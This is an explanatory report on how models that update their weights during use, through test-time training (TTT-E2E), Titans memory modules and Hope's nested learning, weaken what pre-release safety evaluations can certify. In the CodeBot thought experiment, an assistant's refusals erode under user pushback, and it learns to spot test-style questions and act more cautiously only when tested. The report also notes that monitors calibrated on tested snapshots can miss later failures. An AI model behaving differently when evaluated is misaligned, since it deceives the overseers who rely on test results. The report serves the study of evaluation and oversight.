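# Test-time training and other weight updates during use: what a safety evaluation before release can certify

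## What a safety evaluation tests, and how a model can change afterwards

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it will write malware on request. Developers and government institutes run these tests before release, and regulators and customers read the results as a description of the product in use. For most language models that reading is fair, because the product uses the same model that the evaluators tested. Some newer models keep learning after release, so the model in use may differ from the one they tested.

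Suppose a coding assistant passes its safety tests on a Monday and is released that afternoon. Whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, an automatic process slightly adjusts the model's weights. By Friday the assistant has the same name and the same model card (the document in which a developer publishes test results), but its weights are different. Monday's result may well still hold, but the result alone can't show that it does, because nobody has tested the updated model.

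### Weights and gradient steps

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose output depends on the input and on a very large set of numbers, the weights (or parameters). Training sets those numbers. The developer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output falls from the desired one, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. The error measure is the loss, L, and one such move is a gradient step:

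θ' = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights before the step and θ' for all the weights after it. The gradient, ∇L(θ), lists how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased. The learning rate, η, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The minus sign moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Training a large model takes many of these steps.

A model with only one weight shows the mechanism. Suppose it multiplies its input by θ = 1.5. For the input 3, it outputs 4.5, but the right answer is 6. With the squared error as the loss, L is 2.25 and the gradient is −9. A step with η = 0.01 raises the weight to 1.59, which raises the output to 4.77 and lowers the loss to about 1.51. The step also changes the model's answer to the input 10 from 15 to 15.9, though no one trained it on that input or checked how its answer changed.

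Large networks have far more capacity to keep such side effects small, and often they do. But side effects can still occur, because the same weights are used to answer many different requests.

### What a test result establishes

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these stages, from initial training to updates after release, as often overlapping and repeating. Testers still need a fixed version to test, so they evaluate a snapshot (or checkpoint), which is the model with its weights as they stand at one moment.

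xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is unusually exact on this point. The company ran all the evaluations in the card on a "near-final release checkpoint", so a small gap between the tested weights and the shipped ones may have existed from the first day. The card also describes conditions around the weights. In the version that other companies' software calls, xAI puts a fixed text reminding the model of the safety policy before every conversation, and filters screen the inputs for abuse.

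Suppose testers send a snapshot 1,000 requests for malware and it refuses 990. They have learned that these weights, under this standing text and these settings, refused 99% of these requests. People usually extrapolate from such a result in two ways. They extend it to requests that nobody tried, which ordinary statistics gives some support if the test requests resemble the real ones. They also extend it to whatever weights users will meet, but the test provides no evidence for this because all 1,000 requests went to the same set of weights.

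In practice, testers examine more than one snapshot of a model. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (May 2026), note that they also test versions with extra fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and versions from before harmlessness training. These tests give some idea of what a determined user could turn the model into. But testers choose only a handful of versions, and a model that learns from its users may become different from all of them.

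### The frozen-model premise

The second extrapolation needs no evidence if the weights never change. The frozen-model premise is that what the testers verified before release still holds afterwards, because the weights are the same. Fazl Barez explains how much safety evaluations depend on this premise in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A government institute receives a model M, tests it, and writes a report on it, and then M is released to the public. The report is useful because the tested model and the released model are identical.

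For years, it was reasonable to assume that a model would not change while people were using it. Developers updated their models in separate, deliberate phases. They collected feedback, trained a new version, tested it and replaced the old one. An evaluation therefore stayed valid until the next version arrived, and developers could evaluate that version too.

Some developers promise in writing to keep a released model's weights fixed. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic tells customers that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and that an updated model gets a new ID. According to the same page, the software around the weights, such as the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each word from the model's probabilities, can change over time, and this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. The promise therefore does not guarantee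 identical behaviour, but it removes the largest source of change and gives testers and users a shared name for the same weights and configuration.

The Monday-to-Friday case above comes from Barez's illustration of an imaginary assistant called CodeBot, which he follows over six months. He describes three ways it could change without anyone attacking it. In the first, CodeBot learns from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and it ends up knowing more about exploiting them than it did when testers measured that ability. In the second, users push back when it refuses ("I'm a security professional"), and most of them are telling the truth. If the updates reward whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns that pushback usually comes from honest people, and it refuses less and less. In the third, it learns to recognise the formal, systematic phrasing of test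 questions and behaves more cautiously there than elsewhere.

These examples are thought experiments, and they don't show that any real model has drifted this way. They are plausible because a model learns to refuse through gradient steps, like everything else it learns, and later steps change the same weights. Neural networks are known to lose old abilities while learning new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Barez points out that a model able to forget a skill can forget its safety training too, since no barrier separates "safety weights" from "capability weights". How much it forgets under small, ordinary updates has to be measured by experiment.

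Developers could repeat the tests after each update, but the researcher Stephanie Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current evaluations cost too much to run continually. She and Barez also both worry that a model that learns from everything it encounters will learn from the tests too, and may get better at passing them without getting any safer. Testers could avoid this by switching off learning in the copy they test, but repeated testing would still be expensive.

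Weight updates can also make monitoring after release less reliable. Developers commonly filter a model's inputs and outputs and run other monitors that read its written reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that developers calibrate these tools on the snapshot they tested before release. Once the weights change, a monitor may raise alarms over inputs that the updated model has learned to handle, or miss a kind of failure that the tested model never had.

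Barez would like to monitor a model's internal mechanisms instead of its behaviour. If researchers could identify, say, the 50 internal features that make a model refuse, they could check after every batch of updates that those features were still in place. This might be quicker than sampling thousands of prompts, and might catch decay before any behaviour changed. He acknowledges that the tools don't exist yet. Current methods for reading a network's internals describe a static model, and few can follow a feature through a million updates.

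### Four levels of learning after release

Learning after release is called continual learning, and it includes more than changes to a model's weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems into four levels by where the learning is stored.

| Level | What changes with experience | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing; each query stands alone | – |
| In-context (CL1) | The text of the current conversation | Until the session ends |
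| Storage-based (CL2) | An external store, such as saved notes or documents | Across sessions |
| Parameter-based (CL3) | The system's parameters, such as its weights | Across sessions |

Their definition of "frozen" is stricter than Barez's. He calls any model frozen if its weights stay fixed, including a chatbot that looks up a user's name in its saved notes. On their scale that chatbot is at CL2, and an ordinary chat session, in which each answer depends on what came before, is already at CL1. So hardly any product people use today is frozen in the strict sense, even if its weights never change. One system can also combine several levels.

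Text memory changes behaviour too, sometimes a great deal. A coding agent that reads its accumulated notes at the start of each task will act differently from one with an empty notes file, and an evaluation run with an empty file can miss this. The essay series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* counts such files as an early form of continual learning. This report focuses on weights, however, because harmful changes to them are harder to correct. A person can open a notes file, find the harmful entry and delete it. A developer who kept the released weights can restore them, but this erases everything the model has learned since, and no one has a reliable way to remove a single bad lesson from the weights and keep the good ones.

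Two familiar ways of changing weights also fall outside the subject. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude them because neither involves the continuous, automatic adaptation to experience that worries them. One is the release of a new version. For example, OpenAI's original GPT-5 snapshot, dated August 2025, shuts down on 11 December 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page names a later model as the replacement. Each model has its own name, and the developer can test the new one before anybody uses it. The other is fine-tuning by a customer, who uploads examples and orders a training run. This produces weights that the developer's original tests never covered, but only because someone decided to produce them. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. From 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training runs, though models they have already tuned will work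 until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

The line between releasing new versions of a model and continual learning is not sharp. A company that retrains its product on user data and ships the result every few hours is, strictly speaking, releasing new versions, but the process looks much more like continual learning than like an annual release. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (December 2025) reported that the coding company Cursor updated its Tab model several times a day. He also wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. A month later, Barez thought this was still fairly distant for frontier models. Companies have been moving towards such models since then.

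### Which weights, for how long, and for whom

The four levels do not cover one important case. Some models take gradient steps on a document while they read it and then discard the changes. The weights change, as in CL3, but the change disappears at the end, as in CL1. Which weights change, how long the change lasts and who shares it are separate questions, and all three are worth asking about any system that updates its weights in use.

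An update may change every weight in the model or only a small part. That part may be a memory module designed to be rewritten, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the main weights stay fixed. A smaller part is easier to inspect, store and remove. Updating it can still affect the model's behaviour as a whole, because each answer depends on both the fixed and the changing weights. An adapter can therefore change how a model responds to a dangerous request even when all the weights the developer tested stay the same.

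How long updates last matters because they can accumulate until a reset, which discards them and restores the released weights. If the model is reset after every document, it starts each new one with exactly the weights that the testers examined. Their result applies to that starting point, but how far a single document can change the model before the next reset remains unknown. Without resets, each update builds on earlier ones, and the model's distance from the tested weights has no built-in limit.

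A developer can keep a separate set of weight changes for each user or fold everyone's data into one central model. With separate sets, a harmful change affects only the user whose data caused it, but there are many more models to test. Wilf-Townsend expects at least as many models as users. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company with its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new snapshots a day. A central model is far easier to test because it has only one current snapshot at any time, but it applies what it learns from some users to all of them.

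## A model that trains on its own input: TTT-E2E

TTT-E2E trains a language model on each text while processing it, uses the changed weights to continue the text or respond to it, and then resets them. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) presented the method in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* as a way to handle very long texts with less computation. Because the updates are temporary, the method departs only mildly from the premise that a model's weights stay frozen after release. Within one long text, however, the weights may move more than a hundred gradient steps from their released values.

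### From rotated photographs to language models

The name "test-time training" comes from work on photographs. An image classifier trained on clean pictures makes far more mistakes on blurred or noisy ones. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, let the classifier adjust its weights to each picture before classifying it. A new picture has no label, so they added a second task whose answer is known. A program rotates the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. Both tasks share the network's early layers, so gradient steps on the rotation task also change the features the classifier uses.

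The researchers trained the network for ten gradient steps on copies of a single picture, had it classify the picture, and then discarded the update. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of small photographs on which classifiers do worse than expected, the error rate fell from 16.7% with fixed weights to 15.9%. In an online version, the network took one step per picture and kept every update. Its accuracy on corrupted pictures was still rising towards the end of a stream of 50,000, so by then each answer depended on tens of thousands of earlier pictures.

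A training step on one task may not improve performance on another. For convex losses, a simple and well-behaved class, Sun and colleagues proved that a small step on the rotation loss also lowers the classification loss if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Classification did not improve for pictures of aeroplanes, whose rotation is often either obvious from the margins or impossible to judge. Similarly, training may not improve behaviour that the training signal leaves out, such as a language model's refusals.

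Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied test-time training to language models in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. They used ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. They turned each puzzle's examples into a small training set by treating one example at a time as the question, and by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids. Then they trained a temporary adapter for that puzzle alone. A model with 1 billion parameters solved 29% of 80 puzzles, up from 5%, and one with 8 billion solved 53% of the public validation set.

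Sun, Li and colleagues built the training into the architecture in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024). Their "TTT layers" are a kind of recurrent network, which reads text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and compresses it into a state of fixed size. In a TTT layer, that state is the weights of a small model, which the layer updates with gradient steps as it reads. Researchers call these fast weights. The slow weights around them stay fixed during use (*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training*, 2026).

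### Training while reading

A standard Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses full attention, which compares each new token with every earlier one. This lets it retrieve almost any detail, but the computation per token grows with the length of the text. TTT-E2E uses attention only for recent text and relies on its weights for the rest.

Its attention covers a sliding window of the latest 8K (about 8,000) tokens. As the model reads, it predicts each next token. The text itself contains the right answer, so the model can compute a loss without any help:

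ℓₜ(W) = −log p(xₜ | preceding tokens; W)

Here W stands for the fast weights, and p is the probability that the model gave to xₜ, the token that actually came next. After each batch of b = 1K tokens, the model takes one gradient step on their average loss:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − (η/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

A text of 128K tokens produces 128 such steps. Smaller batches would allow more steps, but these would have to run one after another, and a single unusual token could shift the weights far in the wrong direction. The attention window must be at least as long as a batch, because attention is the model's only access to tokens it has not yet trained on.

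TTT-E2E changes only some of the model's weights. A Transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each token separately). TTT-E2E updates the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second, fixed MLP to protect what the model learned before release. The attention layers are frozen because updating them while the model reads made its original training unstable.

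The version with 760 million parameters changes 88 million of them, nearly 12%. The model fell behind full attention as texts grew longer when Tandon and colleagues let only 1 or 3 of its 24 layers change, but it kept up when they let 6 change. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, used fast weights equal to up to 40% of a model's size. Good performance on long texts therefore seems to require changing a large part of the model, which also gives it more room to depart from the behaviour that testers saw.

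TTT-E2E also trains on its own output. Once its answer has filled a batch, it takes a gradient step on that text before continuing. If it makes a mistake early in a long answer, it can therefore train on that mistake before generating the rest.

### Preparing the starting weights

These steps do little for a model with ordinary training. Tandon and colleagues showed this in a toy experiment with texts of 128 tokens and a small Transformer without attention layers, where training on the text improved predictions only slightly. Ordinary training looks for starting weights W₀ that predict well as they stand. For a text of T tokens, it minimises

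(1/T) Σ ℓₜ(W₀)

TTT-E2E instead minimises the loss that the model will have as its weights change. With one step per token, this is

(1/T) Σ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

The gradient steps on the text are the inner loop, and the search for good starting weights, W₀, is the outer loop. For each training text, the developer runs the inner loop as if the model were in use, then adjusts W₀ so that the same inner loop would have produced better predictions.

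Learning the starting weights this way requires gradients of gradients. With a single weight, one inner step gives w₁ = w₀ − ηℓ′(w₀). A small change in w₀ therefore changes w₁ by 1 − ηℓ″(w₀) times as much, so the outer loop has to compute the second derivative ℓ″. In the toy experiment, a model with starting weights learned this way predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

The outer loop ends before release. In use, only the inner loop runs, and it starts from the same W₀ for every new text.

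### What the experiments found

The main comparison used models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 164 billion tokens. They trained first on web text in 8K-token sequences and then on books, with a separate version for each sequence length up to 128K. Tandon and colleagues measured the loss on held-out books. The alternatives to TTT-E2E included full attention and two recurrent networks, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, which also had an 8K attention window in this comparison.

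TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every length, and its lead stayed about the same up to 128K tokens. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell further behind as texts got longer. Their loss improved up to 32K and then got worse. The researchers attribute this to noisier training on long texts, combined with the networks' inability to use the extra length well.

The differences in loss are small. With 760 million parameters and 8K tokens, full attention scored 2.827, Gated DeltaNet 2.809 and TTT-E2E 2.805, so TTT-E2E typically gave the correct next token about 2% more probability than full attention did. The TTT-E2E architecture, trained and run without an inner loop, scored 2.825, so nearly all of TTT-E2E's lead over full attention came from test-time training and the preparation for it.

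The gain in speed is much larger. On an NVIDIA H100 chip, TTT-E2E processed a 128K-token text 2.7 times faster than full attention. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* reports a 35-fold speedup at 2 million tokens, though the loss measurements stop at 128K.

Most of TTT-E2E's advantage in loss comes from the early part of a text. It is already ahead within the first 1K tokens, before it takes any gradient steps. Tandon and colleagues explain that fixed weights must be good at everything that might follow, while TTT-E2E's starting weights only need to be good at the first batch.

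A safety test made up of short exchanges, such as a one-line request for malware and a short refusal, examines only the starting weights. Each exchange ends long before the first batch is full, so the inner loop never runs.

TTT-E2E is far worse than full attention at exact recall. In one test, the 3-billion-parameter models had to find a pass key hidden in a long, irrelevant text. The last row of the table gives the share of the text that fits inside the attention window.

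| | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Sliding window alone | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| TTT-E2E | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| Text inside the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6% |

TTT-E2E found the key about as often as the same kind of model did without test-time training, which is also about how often a randomly placed key would lie inside the window. The gradient steps therefore seem to have stored almost nothing about the key. According to the researchers, compression keeps what helps to predict the text and leaves out details that seem irrelevant. When the hidden item was a long random identifier, TTT-E2E scored 3% at 128K, against 64% for full attention.

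The same loss might affect a fixed safety text at the start of a conversation, like xAI's. In a TTT-E2E model, the text would leave the window after about 8K tokens and could then influence the model mainly through the weight updates it had caused. A developer could keep the text in the window permanently, but tests on short conversations would not show that this was necessary. Tandon and colleagues did not study this question. They worked with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

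The researchers' check on what happens when the model trains on its own writing was also limited. The models read 8K tokens of a book and wrote another 8K, and the researchers used a separate language model to measure how predictable the result was. TTT-E2E scored better than full attention across 512 texts, and the researchers read about 20 samples and found them reasonable. The text stayed coherent at this length, but that is not evidence about how the model behaves.

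The main practical obstacle is the outer loop, which makes training on 8K-token texts 3.4 times slower than usual. *Select-TTT* (2026) also names expensive training from scratch as a barrier for many earlier designs. It builds on *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), which uses a model's existing MLP weights as its fast weights. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) adapted released models in a similar way after some further training. Its version of Llama-3.1-8B reads the prompt, updates selected MLP weights, writes its answer and then restores the original weights. This version scored 3.9 points higher than the released model on RULER, a set of long-text tests.

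*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that targeted gradient steps on the prompt raised Qwen3-4B's scores by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on parts of two long-text benchmarks. These methods matter for evaluation because anyone who runs an open-weight model can give it an inner loop that its developer never tested.

### How a gradient step can equal attention

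Updating weights seems quite different from reading a long prompt with frozen ones. In the simplest case, however, they give exactly the same result.

Suppose a layer turns each token i into two lists of numbers, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The key works like a label, and the value is the content stored under it. The fast weights form a matrix W, which should return vᵢ when multiplied by kᵢ. The loss is half the squared error, summed over all the pairs:

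L(W) = ½ Σ ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖²

Its gradient is

∇L(W) = Σ (Wkᵢ − vᵢ)kᵢᵀ

where kᵢᵀ is the key written as a row. If W starts at zero, the gradient is −Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ, and one step gives

W = 0 − η∇L(0) = η Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

A later token looks up information with a query q, another list of numbers. Multiplying the new weights by the query gives

Wq = η Σ vᵢ(kᵢᵀq)

The output is therefore a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by kᵢᵀq, which measures how well its key matches the query. This is linear attention, a simpler version of standard Transformer attention because it doesn't convert the match scores into positive weights that add up to one.

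For example, suppose the key (1, 0) has the value 5 and the key (0, 1) has the value 2. With η = 1, the gradient step gives W = (5, 2), and the query (0.9, 0.1) returns 4.7. A frozen layer with linear attention would keep both key-value pairs and compute 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2, which is also 4.7.

Sun and colleagues proved this equivalence for a simple TTT layer. Their loss has no factor of ½, so the learning rate that gives an exact match is ½ instead of 1. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber had already shown in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) that linear attention is formally equivalent to fast-weight networks from the early 1990s.

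The simple formula holds only if the layer computes every gradient at the same starting point. If the layer takes several steps, later gradients depend on earlier updates, which can be useful. In a small model, Sun and colleagues replaced one batch of 2,048 tokens with batches of 16, and perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell from 14.05 to 12.35.

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, extended the result to fast weights with several layers and to updates with momentum. Such a layer still computes a form of linear attention if its last stage is a plain matrix, although the network that processes the keys and queries also changes during the updates. They doubt that these layers work by memorising key-value pairs. When they retrained a language model with every inner step reversed, so that each step worsened the fit between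 keys and values, perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19.

Their proof does not cover TTT-E2E, which trains on next-token prediction instead of matching keys to values. But Tandon and colleagues note that TTT-E2E can also be viewed as a recurrent network, with its fast weights as the state.

The equivalence has a counterpart in the other direction. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that a prompt acts on a frozen Transformer like a change of weights. Let a be the output of an attention layer for some token without the prompt, and a + d its output with the prompt. The matrix W that comes next then produces W(a + d). Without the prompt, the same result would come from the matrix W + ΔW, where

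ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

since multiplying ΔW by a gives Wd. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to newer architectures. The frozen model never actually computes ΔW, and the change differs from token to token, while a TTT-E2E update applies to all later tokens until the next step. Still, a change of weights is not enough by itself to make a model harder to test than one that reads a long prompt.

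### Is it still one fixed function?

This suggests an objection to the whole worry about TTT-E2E. Call the update rule U and the text so far x₁, …, xₜ. With one step per token, the weights after each step are Wₜ = U(Wₜ₋₁, xₜ). Substituting each step into the next removes the intermediate weights, so that

answer = F(x₁, …, xₜ)

The starting weights, the frozen weights and the update rule determine the function F, which never changes. Sun and colleagues describe every sequence-processing layer as having an initial state, an update rule and an output rule. The state is a growing list of keys and values in full attention, and a set of weights in a TTT layer. If testers can evaluate a frozen model with a long context, they should be able to evaluate TTT-E2E too.

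The objection is largely right for TTT-E2E with a reset after every text. The frozen-model premise still holds if it covers the update procedure as well as the released weights. Testers can put a dangerous request after a long document and see how the model responds. They can reproduce any failure by running the same text again, apart from randomness in word choice and small numerical differences. The developer must also keep the learning rate, batch size and reset fixed, since changing any of them produces a different F even if the released weights stay the same.

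In their work on photographs, Sun and colleagues answered a similar objection, that a large enough fixed model could represent any classifier that adapts to its inputs. They agreed, but replied that nobody could train such a model to generalise from finite data without prior knowledge, so the equivalence was of little practical use. Similarly, testers who know that F is fixed still don't know its output for histories they have not tried.

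For texts of the same length, testers face far more possibilities than they could try, whether the model uses TTT-E2E or full attention. But full attention needs so much compute on very long texts that it discourages their use, and TTT-E2E needs much less. After 2 million tokens, a TTT-E2E model would be about 2,000 gradient steps from its starting weights, compared with 128 in the longest loss measurement. Testers could do some runs of that length, but they would have to guess what users will give the model to read. Extrapolating from shorter texts is risky. For example, the loss of Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet improved up to 32K tokens and then got worse.

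Without a reset, the objection is of little help. F still exists, but its input is now everything the model has read since release, possibly from many users. Testers cannot run that history in advance because most of it does not exist yet. An untrained network and its training program also form a fixed function of the training data, so the same argument would let a safety test of the untrained network count as evidence about the finished model, which nobody would accept.

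Keeping updates can improve performance, which gives developers a reason to drop the reset. The 2019 image classifier generally did better on corrupted pictures when it kept its updates. Tandon and colleagues also cite a robot-control experiment where dropping the reset led to a much larger improvement.

As with other weight updates, a bad lesson is harder to remove from fast weights than from readable text, and the equations above show why. In the one-step example, removing a pair is still easy, since subtracting ηv₁k₁ᵀ removes every trace of the first one. After two successive steps, this no longer works. If the first step gives W₁ = ηv₁k₁ᵀ, a step on the second pair gives

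W₂ = ηv₁k₁ᵀ + ηv₂k₂ᵀ − η²(k₁ᵀk₂)v₁k₂ᵀ

The last term combines the two pairs. Subtracting ηv₁k₁ᵀ does not remove it, so some of the first value remains stored under the second key unless the two keys are at right angles.

In TTT-E2E, each batch affects the gradients of later ones through several layers, so the reliable way to remove a passage's influence is to return to the starting weights and process everything else again. This is possible only if someone has kept the text. It takes little compute for one document, but for a model that has learned from its users for months, it means repeating months of updates and produces another set of weights that nobody has tested.

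## Memory modules that learn at several speeds: Titans and Hope

TTT-E2E updates all its fast weights on one schedule and discards every change at the end of the text. Researchers at Google have designed models whose parts learn at different speeds. Titans, published in January 2025, has a memory module whose weights change as the model reads. Hope, published in late 2025, adds blocks that change more slowly and a memory module that changes how it learns. Such a model is harder to test at any one moment, because its parts may have learned from different stretches of text and may next change at different times.

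### Titans: storing what is surprising

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a model with three parts. Attention handles a limited stretch of recent text. The persistent memory is a set of learned numbers that holds knowledge about the task and stays fixed after training. The long-term memory is a small MLP that keeps training while the model reads.

The long-term memory learns to return a value when given a key, as in the linear-attention example. Two fixed matrices turn each token xₜ into a key kₜ and a value vₜ, and the loss measures how far the memory's answer is from the value:

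ℓ(M; xₜ) = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

Here M is the memory network and M(kₜ) is its current output for the key. If the output is already right, the gradient is zero. A large gradient means the token differs from what the memory has stored, so Behrouz and colleagues use the gradient as a measure of surprise. They took the idea from the psychological finding that people tend to remember events that violate their expectations.

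Plain gradient steps have a weakness here. After a few large steps the gradient can become tiny, and the memory then misses whatever follows the surprising moment. The researchers therefore add momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next token. They also add a forgetting gate, which shrinks the old contents to make room for new ones. The full rule is

Sₜ = βₜSₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

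Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Mₜ is the memory's weights after token t, and Sₜ is the update at that token. The learning rate ηₜ sets how much the new surprise contributes to the update, βₜ is the share of the previous update that carries over, and αₜ is the share of the old weights that the memory forgets. All three depend on the token through functions that the developer trains before release and then fixes. To read from the memory, the model turns the current token into a query qₜ and computes M(qₜ), which leaves the weights unchanged.

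Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, and every token has the key 1 and the value 1. Take ½(M − 1)² as the loss, so that the gradient is simply M − 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, forgetting of 0.1 and no momentum, the first two steps are

M₁ = 0.9 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

M₂ = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The third step gives 0.78, and the memory settles at about 0.83. It never reaches 1 because it loses a tenth of its contents at each step. If the following tokens have the key 0, the gradient is zero and the memory only decays, so less than half of the stored value is left after seven of them. If half of each update carries over as momentum, the first three steps give 0.5, 0.95 and 1.13. The memory overshoots 1 because the earlier updates are still increasing it.

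Both effects matter for testing because momentum lets a passage go on changing the memory after the model has finished reading it, while forgetting may weaken the passage's influence before a tester looks for it. How fast the influence fades depends on the text that follows. The memory persists through a long run of tokens with αₜ near 0, but a single token that brings αₜ close to 1 erases almost all of it.

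The largest Titans models in the paper have 760 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. The two best versions averaged 52.5% on eight tests of language and common sense, against 48.6% for a standard Transformer. The memory module without attention scored 51.5%.

Titans is also much better than TTT-E2E at exact recall, probably because its loss rewards storing pairs of keys and values directly. In texts of 16K tokens, the memory module alone found a hidden pass key 96% of the time and a hidden word 81% of the time. Removing the forgetting gate reduced accuracy on long texts from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing momentum instead reduced it to 87.1%. A developer who simplified the update rule to make it easier to test would therefore lose accuracy.

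*Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found more modest benefits. The memory reduced the information lost by splitting text into chunks, and the model matched or beat competitive alternatives. But with the rest of the network frozen, memory updates alone did not produce meaningful learning during use. This suggests adding such a memory to a finished model may change its behaviour only a little. A model trained with its memory from the start could depend on it much more.

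### Nested Learning and the continuum memory system

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a set of learning processes, each with its own data and update frequency. After a Transformer is released, its attention takes in every new token, but its MLPs never change. The researchers compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. They propose adding parts that update at frequencies between these extremes.

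"Nested Learning," the paper that introduces Hope, treats pre-training (the long initial training on large amounts of text) as the slowest of a model's learning processes and draws no clear border between training and use. It recommends designing models that do not rely on separate phases for the two. Such models would have no obvious moment at which to take a snapshot for testing.

The part of the proposal that stores knowledge at several speeds is the continuum memory system. It replaces the single MLP in a Transformer block with a chain of them, and each token passes through the whole chain. Every MLP has its own chunk length, C. It collects gradients over C tokens and changes its weights only at the end of the chunk:

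θ ← θ − Σ ηₜ∇Lₜ(θ), summed over the last C tokens

θ stands for the weights of that one MLP, and Lₜ is the loss for the task, such as predicting the next token. With chunk lengths of 512 and 2,048 tokens, the fast MLP updates four times and the slow one once over the first 2,048 tokens.

The slow MLPs are meant to protect older knowledge. If new text overwrites something in a fast MLP, a slower one may still hold it. The fast MLP can also regain it through its starting weights, which the slower levels help set.

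Behrouz and colleagues describe several versions of the continuum memory system. In the nested version, a faster MLP returns to its learned starting weights whenever the context it has been learning from ends. They describe no such reset for the sequential version. A tester who knows only that a product has a continuum memory system therefore can't tell whether its weights ever return to the tested values.

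Developers need not train these models from scratch. The researchers took Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion parameters, used their existing MLPs as the starting weights of the memory system, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The MLPs stay near their starting weights when the learning rate is close to zero and adapt more to the input when it is higher.

### Hope: a module that changes how it learns

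Titans learns what to store as it reads, but the matrices that produce its keys and values stay fixed, as do the functions that set its learning rate and amount of forgetting. Hope replaces each of these with a memory that also changes as the model reads. Each memory produces its own training target by applying its current weights to the value. The matrix that produces queries stays fixed.

The output of this self-modifying module then passes through a continuum memory system. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes the resulting architecture as having "infinite, looped learning levels", compared with two in Titans.

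The researchers trained Hope from scratch at two sizes, with 760 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They published one set of results in the conference paper that Google announced in November 2025 and another in the longer December version. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) and average accuracy on eight tests of language and common sense. The figures for the Transformer and Titans come from the December version.

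| | 760M: perplexity | 760M: accuracy | 1.3B: perplexity | 1.3B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 24.18 | 50.1% | 17.92 | 53.4% |
| Titans | 20.08 | 51.7% | 15.60 | 56.8% |
| Hope (November) | 20.53 | 52.3% | 15.11 | 57.2% |
| Hope (December) | 18.68 | 52.3% | 14.39 | 58.0% |

Hope's lead over Titans is small. In the conference version of *Nested Learning*, Hope had slightly worse perplexity than Titans at 760 million parameters. The December figures show a clearer lead for Hope, and its lead in accuracy is larger at 1.3 billion parameters than at 760 million. That is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to show how Hope would perform at the scale of a commercial model.

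A more direct test of continual learning used two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang. A Llama model learned them one after the other from material in its context, then translated phrases into English. With ordinary in-context learning, it did much worse than when it learned each language separately. With three additional levels of memory, it almost matched the ordinary model's results from learning the languages separately.

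Hope and Titans are still weak at exact recall. When the model had to find the right line among several similar ones in a 16K-token text, Hope succeeded 14.8% of the time, Titans 8.2% and the Transformer 61.4%. Hope did better on BABILong, a benchmark that requires reasoning over facts scattered through long documents. After fine-tuning for the task, it performed well at up to 10 million tokens. An MLP with a chunk length of 2,048 tokens would change nearly 5,000 times over a text that long.

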